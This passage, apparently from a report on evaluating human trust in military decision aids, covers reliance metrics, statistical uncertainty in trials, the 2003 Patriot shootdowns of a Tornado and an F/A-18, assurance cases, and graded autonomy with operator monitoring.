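A second operator follows the aid in 26 of the 34 disagreements, as often as the best policy does. But under closed canopy he follows it on half of the eight vehicles and gets four right. Under thin cover he rejects it four times, and it was right each time. He gets 88 answers right in total, six fewer than the best policy. The whole shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from following the aid in the wrong cases. A tester who looked only at how often each man followed the aid would prefer the second operator, although the first did better.

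The two men need different training. The first has to learn that the aid sometimes performs worse than he does, and the second has to learn in which situations it does.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly, far less than accepting the wrong recommendations did.

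In a study of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat nearly every group. Even ideal use of the participants' own judgement would have added little. Test teams could compare the benchmark with the baseline before a trial, using separate scores for operators and aid. If the benchmark is barely higher, the trial has little chance of showing that operators and aid do better together.

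The benchmark is hard to estimate when every image is different. Treating each image as a separate situation overstates how well a rational decision-maker would do, because it effectively gives them every answer in advance. Grouping the images into a few types understates their performance, because it leaves out some useful clues. Guo and colleagues calculate the benchmark both ways to get an upper and a lower bound. Their method covers only a choice between two answers, so it does not suit an operator who can adjust a recommended route.

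### What operators thought before they saw the advice

Schemmer and colleagues derive two measures from the answer a person gives before seeing the advice:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which he switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which he kept his answer.

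In the hotel review experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance. Relative self-reliance was 72 per cent without explanations and 69 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations seem to have helped people accept good advice without making them much more likely to accept bad advice.

Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for teams that outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, and neither group in their study did. The aid clearly helped the open-ground operators in the two-terrain example, but they would also fail this standard because their 98 per cent is below the aid's 99. The standard is useful for testing whether an operator adds anything to a system, but it is too strict for judging whether his trust is sensible.

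Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used simple measures of over-reliance and under-reliance, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and two used an approach based on whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. If an operator mistakes a tractor for a tank, the AI makes the same mistake, and he keeps his answer, the simple measure counts this as over-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because the AI did not change his mind.

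The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. If testers publish the count for all eight, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. Published rates are a poor benchmark for military operators because 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

Later experiments give reasons to report responses to good and bad advice separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice when they had been wrong, but also more likely to accept wrong advice when they had been right. A single acceptance rate would not show that the examples helped in some cases and hurt in others.

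In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There was no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If advice is mostly correct, people can raise their overall rate of appropriate reliance just by following it more often.

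In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) proposes comparing people's accuracy before and after they see wrong advice. Suppose that, before seeing the aid's labels, the forest operators had correctly identified nine of the ten vehicles it mislabelled. They were right on only two after seeing the labels, so their accuracy on those vehicles would have fallen from 90 to 20 per cent. Liu also wants testers to report how much people gain from correct advice, because an operator who rejected everything would look perfect on the wrong labels. In the art-judging data that Liu reanalysed, people who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

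Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice can change how they use that advice. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, though slightly higher discrimination loss. A trial in which operators answer first may therefore give too favourable a picture of a system that will show its label immediately in the field. The team could run some trials each way and report the results separately.

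### How certain the verdict can be

Uncertainty in the test figures limits how confidently a team can judge whether an operator's trust is calibrated. Over forest, the aid was right in 90 of 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from 82 to 95 per cent. The team therefore cannot say that an operator who expects it to be right 85 times in 100 undertrusts it, but one who expects 99 overtrusts it by at least 4 percentage points. Testers need to be able to report "undecided" as well as overtrust and undertrust, particularly for conditions with few trials.

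The trials give good evidence that the aid is worse over forest, but no firm evidence that operators relied on it less there. If terrain made no difference, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of a drop as large as the aid's, from 99 to 90 correct labels. The chance of a drop as large as the one in operators' acceptance, from 99 to 94 per cent, would be about 12 per cent.

It is also uncertain whether the aid made operators less accurate over forest. If their 95 per cent accuracy without the aid comes from a separate 100 trials, the 7-point loss has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. A team can get a clearer answer from the same number of vehicles by testing each one with and without the aid. Suppose operators got eight vehicles right without the aid but wrong with it, and one wrong without the aid but right with it. If the aid were as likely to help as to harm, a split that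 uneven would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. The same person should not see a vehicle twice within a few days, because they may remember it.

The over-reliance rate is the least certain figure, because it depends only on the trials in which the aid was wrong. Over forest, the observed rate of 8 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, and one error on open ground is far too few to estimate the rate there. To measure a rate of 80 per cent to within 10 points, testers need about 60 wrong labels, which would take about 600 ordinary trials over forest or 6,000 on open ground.

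Testers can run fewer trials if they plant wrong labels, but operators who see many errors will start to check more. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half its advice was wrong, which gave them plenty of errors to study. An operator whose aid is wrong once in 100 labels may behave quite differently. A reasonable compromise is to plant a few errors late in the event, in conditions where the aid actually fails.

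The more complicated measures are also uncertain. Guo and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded trials and recalculating the measure each time. If each operator completed many trials, the team should sample operators, keeping all of each operator's trials together, rather than sample single trials, because one person's decisions are not independent of each other.

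### Asking operators where the system will fail

Testers can check whether operators know the system's operating envelope by asking them to predict its failures. Schemmer and colleagues cite work by Chandrasekaran and others on whether people can learn to predict an AI's behaviour, and report that this ability is associated with more appropriate reliance.

The team could show the operator 40 forest scenes he has not seen before, 20 that the aid labelled correctly and 20 that it got wrong. They would hide the labels, tell him that half are wrong, and ask him to pick out those scenes. If he guessed, he would find ten on average. If he finds 15, he almost certainly knows something about where the aid fails, because a guesser would do that well only about once in 500 attempts.

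The even split matters because an operator tested on ordinary forest scenes could score 90 per cent by always predicting that the aid would be right. That score would make him look well informed even though he hadn't identified a single failure.

A finer test is to have operators estimate the probability that the aid is right in each scene. Suppose the aid is wrong in two of 80 forest scenes with thin cover and eight of 20 with closed canopy. One operator gives it a 90 per cent chance of being right in every scene. Another gives it 98 per cent under thin cover and 60 per cent under closed canopy. Both operators are almost exactly right on average, but only the second can tell which scenes most need a second look.

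The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, can distinguish the two operators. For each scene, the tester subtracts the stated probability from 1 if the aid was right or from 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages the squares over all scenes. Lower scores are better. The first operator scores 0.090 and the second 0.068.

An operator can predict performance well and still make bad decisions. In one dataset Liu examined, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at judging their own performance, but they did no better when the AI's advice was wrong. Testers should therefore compare an operator's predictions with what he does when he is free to reject the aid. If he can pick out its likely failures but still accepts wrong labels in flight, more instruction about its limits will probably not help. He may be too busy to check, or the display may make checking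 too slow.

Some of the scenes should show conditions that nobody has tested, such as snow, and the possible answers should include "not tested". An operator who confidently predicts that the aid will work in those conditions is going beyond the evidence, even if he turns out to be right.

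## Cases in which trust exceeded the evidence

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Findings from several later inquiries make it possible to compare what testers had tried with what the crews believed, and to judge how far misplaced trust accounts for the losses.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signals). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

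John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that its designers adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly, and its software handled ambiguous cases poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to control every step of an interception, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army kept using it afterward.

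### What the tests had covered

Razin and Alexander report that before the 2003 war, Patriot's testers had flown a few intercept tests against aircraft, tracked tens of passes by live aircraft, and run hundreds of simulated aircraft tracks. Coalition aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties (41,000 according to the Defense Science Board, 2005), many with features that the tests had lacked. Neither the board's public summary (its full report is classified) nor the British inquiry gives the number of tests, so the test figures come from Razin and Alexander alone, although Alexander works for the Pentagon office that oversees such testing.

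If the testers had run 300 simulated tracks of friendly aircraft and the system had classified every one correctly, the result would still have been compatible, by the rule of three, with an error rate of 1 in 100, or about 410 misclassified aircraft in 41,000 sorties. The coalition lost two, or one for every 20,500 sorties. To rule out a rate that high, the testers would have needed about 61,000 tracks without an error. Even that number is too low, because the Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

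Nobody could have flown that many test sorties, but testers could have covered more varied conditions with far less effort. The Tornado was descending towards its base near the battery and not answering electronic identification queries. A few dozen simulated descents with the reply switched off would have tested that combination.

The tests had also been too small to show how batteries depend on one another. In its report for 2004, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, noted that it had only one simulator for feeding artificial targets to real Patriot equipment during the initial operational tests, which limited those tests to one battery at a time. The office wanted one or two more simulators, and tests during large exercises with many types of aircraft. A year later, it added that tests of a whole battalion needed realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

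Live firings of the newest interceptor, the PAC-3, measured whether it launched and hit its target. FlightGlobal's *Overcoming recent test failures will be crucial to US ballistic missile defence* describes four operational tests in early 2002, in which three of seven interceptors failed to launch. Of the other four, two destroyed ballistic missiles, one hit its target without destroying it, and one missed a cruise missile. Even seven hits would have provided no evidence that the system could recognise a friendly aircraft.

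Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown the Army that the Patriot system sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the mistakes but never tested whether they could.

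### What the Army and its crews believed

The Army's confidence in Patriot came largely from the system's apparent success against Scuds in 1991. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Users continued to believe that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board separately found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system, so this part of the account does not depend on Hawley.

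Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The board thought the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training. After 1991 the Army had cut crews' training and the experience it required of them, apparently because more automation seemed to call for less skill.

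Instructors had drilled the crews in routines, and crews who performed them well counted as ready for combat. The crews had little practice in doubting a track, and they did not have the organisation's test results. It is hard to call their trust careless, because they had no reason to allow for a fault they had never heard of or seen in training.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also attributes automation bias partly to an organisation's training, processes and policies. It compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based air defence system, and concludes that two organisations can use similar technology in very different ways.

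Trusting Patriot without question would have made more sense in the war its designers expected. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. But in 30 days of fighting in 2003, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every missile.

When friendly aircraft are so common and enemy missiles so rare, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms will be false. A system that recognised every enemy missile and misclassified only one friendly sortie in 4,500 would still raise about nine false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew told to fire at every alarm would be wrong about half the time. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, about 99 per cent of the same system's alarms would have been correct.

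Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units in 2003, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. For a crew deciding whether to accept an alarm, that figure matters more than the rate of one loss in 20,500 sorties, which would concern a pilot more. With so few engagements, the true share could be from 2 to 52 per cent. Even 2 per cent is hard to reconcile with a rule never to question the system.

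### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew fired on an RAF Tornado, the second of two returning to an air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards it. The crew queried the track electronically, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

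The inquiry found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the types available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement also did too little to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

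The identification system had failed in both the battery and the aircraft. A friendly aircraft should answer a query in one of several modes, including an encrypted one and a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode. The Tornado's equipment had passed a check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for an aircraft that could not identify itself.

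The battery was also short of information because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder. It also criticised air route planning that did not account for the positions of Patriot batteries, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without identification.

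The crew's decision to fire at once reflected its trust in the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had completed its training, but the training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

The crew had about a minute according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 report. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. Razin and Alexander say that the operators had time to examine the track and either stop the launch or destroy the interceptor in flight. That is plausible if they had a minute, but in ten seconds a crew that believed a missile was heading for its radar could have done little more than follow its drill.

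US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a 2004 military news release. Both points agree with the British findings, but they don't explain why those procedures allowed a single missing reply to lead to the shootdown.

### The F/A-18

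After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. In effect, this reduced their reliance on Patriot without changing how it worked.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the battery was in automatic mode, so a ready launcher would fire without any further order. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

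The interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist. PAC-3 interceptors carry their own seeker, which searches for a target during the final approach. This one found the F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

This loss is a weaker example of overtrust than the first, because the commanders already doubted the system and so had set up a precaution. But the precaution depended on everyone remembering that "ready" now amounted to permission to fire. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Operators therefore get a second look without the standby procedure.

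### How much of the failure trust explains

In both cases, trust was one of several causes. A more sceptical crew could have compensated for some of the others, but not all.

| Problem | Tornado | F/A-18 | Could more scepticism have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria fitted a descending aircraft | Interference created a false missile track | Yes, with practice in recognising false alarms |
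| Identification | Aircraft's transponder had failed, and the battery lacked some codes | Little bearing, since the track was false | Partly, if the crew knew how often replies failed |
| Communication | Weak link to headquarters | An order had an effect the director did not intend | Little |
| Firing procedure | Training favoured early firing | Automatic mode fired once a launcher was ready | Yes for the Tornado, less clearly for the F/A-18 |

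The role of trust in a shootdown is better measured by how much would have changed if the crew had trusted the system less, with everything else the same, than by a share of the blame. Razin and Alexander think that removing any one of the many causes would have prevented each shootdown. If so, each cause was necessary and their shares cannot add up to 100 per cent. Firing doctrine and training make up one of the inquiry's eight factors for the Tornado, but that does not mean that an eighth of the blame belongs to trust. Less trust would probably have changed the outcome in that case, provided that the crew really had about a minute.

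In the F/A-18 case, trust mattered most before and after the order that led to the launch. Confidence in automatic mode had led the Army to rely on it in crowded airspace, and nobody destroyed the interceptor once it was in flight. Confusion about the mode better explains the order itself. The director needed to understand the system better to foresee what his command would do, and better-calibrated trust would not have given him that understanding.

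People without Patriot's automation also misidentified their own side. The Defense Science Board counts a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The board blamed poor identification equipment and poor information sharing across the whole air defence system, and noted that the encrypted identification mode had performed badly in many training exercises. Crews who distrusted Patriot would still have had to decide with much the same faulty information.

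Hawley and his colleagues, who reviewed the shootdowns for the Army in 2004, traced the crews' behaviour to the system's design. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the review, described the operator's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Laboratory experiments on complacency suggest that people do such work badly, whatever their attitude to the machine.

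### Signs that were visible beforehand

Patriot's 1991 record came from engaging ballistic missiles, but the Army treated it as a reason to trust the system to identify everything in the sky. Razin and Alexander think that confidence from these earlier successes contributed to both shootdowns. A Scud interception shows only that the system can recognise and hit a Scud, but the mistake is easy to make because the same crew, screen and launcher handle both missiles and aircraft. Testers can look for this error by asking which trials support each capability that operators believe a system has.

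The same substitution continued after the war. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Texas television station, said that by February 2004 the Army was uniformly praising Patriot for shooting down all nine ballistic missiles it had engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable, and called the missile defence a substantial success. That verdict is fair, but it applies only to missile defence and has no bearing on the two aircraft.

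There had also been signs of both kinds of failure in 1991. Patriot failed to engage a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and there were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley calls these reports anecdotal, so they could not have supported an estimate of how often such mistakes happened, but they were a good reason to investigate. Testers would have learned more about classification from ten recorded close calls than from ten more interceptions, because each close call would have supplied the flight path, the identification reply and the point at which someone had doubts.

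An episode in The Register (2004) suggests how a near miss can go unrecorded. A witness describes a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in on a crew and shouting at them not to shoot. The account is second-hand, and the crew may not have been about to cause a friendly loss. If they were, their log would show only that they held their fire, which looks the same as good judgement.

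Crews rarely overruling a system can be another sign of too much trust, but it can also have other causes. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, and trainees rarely override a system when nearly all the alarms are real, however sceptical they are.

Pressure to field a system is easier to document, although its part in the shootdowns is uncertain. FlightGlobal reported that after the PAC-3's test failures in 2002, the Army planned to continue limited production and demonstrate its repairs in the summer and autumn of 2003. The war began in March 2003, before those demonstrations were due. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that the interceptor had gone to war after falling short in its tougher tests. But in those tests it had mostly failed to launch or to hit its target, and no inquiry linked these failures to either shootdown.

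Better evidence comes from a 2006 test of Patriot software that the Army had rewritten after the war to correct many of the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley's team found that the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the intended standard of performance. During the test, attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still much too frequent. The request to release the software to units nevertheless reported that all was well with the system and mostly ignored the problems with operators' performance.

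The Army's way of organising tests made these problems easy to set aside. It treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of system performance, and testers often relied on questionnaires that asked operators for their opinions. Hawley points out that operators new to a system do not know what they are missing. When problems did appear, officials tended to call them training issues that could be fixed later, but mostly they were not fixed. In 2017, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

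### The cost of too little trust

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign.

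The restriction left a gap in the protection of coalition troops. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none had caused damage or casualties. The restriction caused no deaths only because no more missiles happened to come. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

It is hard to say whether the Air Force trusted Patriot too little. Of the ten tracks that the system had classified as ballistic missiles and engaged, nine were ballistic missiles, which is consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from 56 to almost 100 per cent. Another wrong engagement would have killed more airmen, while a missile that got through might have killed many soldiers. The right choice depended on how many missiles Iraq was still likely to fire and whether anyone could correct the fault in the meantime. A blanket rule was simple and quick to impose, but it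 took away a task that Patriot had done well along with one it had done badly.

The earlier standby procedure was a reasonable response to doubt, but crews had to improvise it during a war, and it contributed to the second shootdown. Lower trust does not make people safer if operators can act on it only through an untested workaround.

Hawley also warns that operators who distrust automation too much could be overwhelmed in a mass attack, because they would delay a system that has to engage many missiles at once. No such attack occurred in 2003, so this is a prediction.

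Operators can refuse to use a system without undertrusting it. In the 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration abandoned an automated air traffic control system after spending more than $3.5 billion on it. Controllers had been reluctant to accept the system, but operational tests had also suggested that it might not be reliable enough. Their reluctance may have been well calibrated, and the money was wasted because the evidence came so late.

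### Judging the crews afterwards

People who know how an event ended tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. This hindsight bias affects any judgment of whether an operator trusted a system too much. Everyone who studies the Tornado track now knows what it was, but the crew saw a missile symbol and an unanswered query, and had very little time.

Hawley thinks the Army's board fell into this error over the F/A-18. The board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because enough information had been available to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the director and crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, quotes a Central Command spokeswoman who said no disciplinary action was warranted. The two accounts are compatible if the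 command did not follow the board's recommendation.

Hawley's own account needs similar care. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning about automation in air defence, and a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation later told him it had predicted everything that happened. The paper drew on general research about people and automation, so it could hardly have foreseen a failed power supply in a Tornado or a misunderstood order about launchers. People also remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. His argument is stronger where it rests on the operational tests, because testers recorded the misclassified tracks before anyone knew how the war would turn out.

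Collections of accidents have a related weakness because they include only cases that ended badly. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines the Patriot losses alongside the shooting down of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. These cases show how people and automated systems can fail together. But in 2003, crews with the same training and much the same trust also successfully engaged real missiles nine times. Whether an investigator judged firing quickly to be reckless or sound would depend on whether they looked only at the two failures or only at the nine successes.

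Testers can reduce hindsight bias by replaying the recorded track to crews who have had the same training but do not know what the object turned out to be. They would have to mix the track with real missile tracks and ordinary air traffic, and give the crews the same time to decide as the original crew had. If 16 of 20 crews also fired, the fault would lie mainly in the training, the display and the rules, and replacing the original crew would achieve little. If only two fired, investigators would have better grounds for asking what the original crew had done differently.

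## Setting and revising what operators may rely on the system for

The US Army first told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode, then came to rely on it in airspace the system's record did not cover. Such a change is easier to notice if someone has written down the task, the conditions, the supervision operators must provide and the remaining doubts.

### From evidence to a permission

An assurance case gives the reasons for a written permission. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide such a case into claims, evidence and an argument for why trial results support a claim about the system in service. They worry most about cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument, because these look complete.

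A claim for the threat-recognition aid might be that it finds at least 98 in 100 vehicles over open ground. The evidence is 270 trials without a miss, which supports a miss rate of at most about 1.1 per cent. The argument has to show that the unit will use the same software as in the trials, fly at similar heights and look for vehicles hidden in similar ways. If the testers flew in summer and the unit deploys in winter, the trial results are still valid, but the argument no longer shows that they apply to the unit's missions.

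The aid missed three of 30 vehicles over forest. The brigade could approve it for open ground and require someone to check the video independently after every forest pass. It could also agree to lift that check if a later version misses no more than two of 124 vehicles in new forest trials.

Two misses in 124 trials would support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is at most 5 per cent. If the present aid misses one vehicle in ten, it has about 1 chance in 4,000 of doing that well, so repeating the trials without improving it would waste flying hours. A version that missed only 1 per cent of vehicles would pass 87 per cent of the time. The brigade could instead require 59 trials without a miss, which would support the same claim, but the version with a 1 per cent miss rate would then fail almost half the time.

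The wording of the permission matters as much as the numbers. To check independently, the reviewer should see the video without the aid's marks, since people may look less carefully once they have seen the machine's results. Operators must also be able to recognise the permission's conditions in flight. "Forest" is a usable limit, but "more than 45 per cent canopy cover" is not if nobody in the control station can estimate it. The permission should also list untested conditions, such as snow.

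In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends a similar approach called task-based certification. Testers certify a system for specific tasks, much as people earn qualifications one at a time, and withhold certification for tasks where it has not proved trustworthy enough. The Department also advises programmes to record how much risk they will tolerate before deployment. It acknowledges that assurance cases take time and money, become intricate for complex systems, and leave overall confidence hard to calculate.

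Testers do not normally grant the permission. Richard and colleagues point out that the decision to field a system usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation, which also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. A commander may reasonably accept a weak claim in an emergency, but the assurance case should still show how weak it is.

### Widening authority in stages

Some systems are too dangerous to test fully in realistic conditions, and too complicated for anyone to trust a simulation of them. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, suggests treating these systems like junior doctors. Newly qualified doctors start with low-risk tasks while a senior colleague watches and asks what they would do in harder cases. As they show competence, they get riskier tasks and less supervision.

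Porter and colleagues call the military version graded autonomy with limited capability fielding. Their example is an uncrewed fighter that can perform several kinds of mission. Developers finish all its capabilities, but testers first certify it only for reconnaissance, the least risky useful task. While it flies those missions, its software also records the decisions it would have made if allowed to attack. If evaluators find these "shadow" decisions good enough, the fighter may go on to jam enemy equipment, at first with a person approving each attack and later with less supervision.

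The shadow decisions come from real missions, with real clutter and enemies, and a bad one harms nobody. However, if the fighter would have jammed a radar, the record contains that decision but not the enemy's response or the fighter's next move. Evaluators also have to find out what the target really was, which may be impossible after a flight over hostile territory. Reconnaissance flights may also stay well away from the places where an attack would be hardest to judge.

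The comparison with doctors also has a weakness, because success at one task is a weaker sign of success at the next for a machine than for a person. A year of good reconnaissance is poor evidence that a system will perform well in attack unless its shadow decisions are also good.

Space agencies have used a similar approach where a mistake would be expensive rather than lethal. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes how NASA introduced AEGIS, software that chooses targets for scientific instruments (unrelated to the Navy's Aegis). Operators let it carry out more and more of the planning steps before allowing it to make the observations. During trials in Chile's Atacama Desert, a European team started its rover on simple commands and gave it more complex tasks over several days as it performed well.

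Hobbs and colleagues also proposed nine trust readiness levels for use alongside a separate nine-level scale for the technology. At each level, a particular group of people must find the system's performance acceptable, understandable or both.

| Level | Who must be satisfied | In what setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Designer | The concept, then the task |
| 3 and 4 | Tester | The task, then several task conditions, including some that could cause errors |
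| 5 | Operator | A simulated environment |
| 6 | Operator | A relevant environment |
| 7 | Operator | An operational environment |
| 8 | Operator | Several task conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | The same range of conditions as level 8 |

Users are over-confident in a system that scores high for trust and low for readiness, and under-confident in one that scores low for trust and high for readiness. The scale is useful because a programme cannot pass level 4 on engineers' opinions alone. Level 8 would also have required Patriot's crews to practise on the false tracks the system was known to produce, but they accepted it without that practice.

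But operators can find a system acceptable and easy to understand and be wrong about both, so their predictions need to be checked against the system's results at each level. The order of the upper levels is also questionable, because operators reach a real operational environment at level 7 but need not encounter the conditions known to cause errors until level 8. Training with failures works in a simulator, so showing operators those failures at level 5 seems safer. Hobbs and colleagues themselves say the criteria need more research.

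### When the extra evidence is worth the risk

Limited fielding produces evidence that no test range can supply, but it exposes people to a system that testers have not finished evaluating. The automated vehicle completed 300 lowland routes without a failure, which is still compatible with a failure rate of one in 100. If the army then allows 1,000 more routes with a safety driver on board, it should be prepared for an average of up to ten failures. A driver who catches nine in ten would miss one of them. The army would need separate evidence for that nine-in-ten rate, because people tend to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

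Supervision helps most when failures develop slowly and someone can reverse them. A senior surgeon can take over in the middle of an operation, and a safety driver can brake. A person who approves a missile launch in a few seconds has much less chance of correcting a mistake. Porter and colleagues suggest safety software that takes control if a vehicle leaves its permitted conditions, for example by entering the wrong area. NASA's Curiosity rover has software of this kind, which checks the rover's state eight times a second while it drives and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far.

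Consent is harder to settle. Patients can normally refuse treatment by a trainee, but soldiers have little say in which equipment they use, and civilians beside the road have none. But if crews who drive the supply route by hand keep getting ambushed, waiting another year for better evidence could lead to more deaths than a supervised trial would.

A new stage is easiest to defend when it tests something cheaper trials could not, when operators would notice a failure, and when one failure would do limited harm. The programme should also fix in advance how many failures will end the stage. Otherwise, people can argue after each failure that it should not count.

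### Watching the system and its operators

Porter and colleagues want autonomous systems to record their own inputs, outputs and, where possible, the steps between them. A tester's note such as "vehicle under trees, poor light" leaves out most of what the software received, and two scenes that look the same to the tester may produce different outputs. Porter and colleagues would formally require recording equipment from the start, along with secure ways to send and store the data. An enemy who read the records might learn how the system works, and one who altered them might corrupt its next round of training.

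The system's own log does not contain everything a programme needs, so the unit should also record when operators override the system, check it or switch it off. Richard and colleagues warn that approval rates can rise because a system has become more reliable or because operators have come to approve it out of habit. They recommend recording each rejection and the operator's reason for it.

Random audits can help tell the two apart. Each month, a unit could pick 60 outputs that operators had accepted and have someone else check them thoroughly. If the usual error rate among accepted outputs is 1 per cent, the checks would find three or more errors in only about one month in 45. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the unit would have a 58 per cent chance of finding three or more in the first month and an 83 per cent chance of doing so at least once in two months. Sixty checks a month are therefore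 enough to detect a large rise in the error rate fairly soon, but not a small rise.

An audit of accepted outputs will not find vehicles that the aid never marked. To check for such misses, the unit has to review some passes on which the aid marked nothing, or park its own vehicles under trees and fly over them.

New uses need as much attention as new software. If operators start using the aid to look for people on foot, the permission does not cover that use, however good the aid's record with vehicles. A log that includes the purpose of each flight would let the programme notice a new use early and decide whether to test or forbid it.

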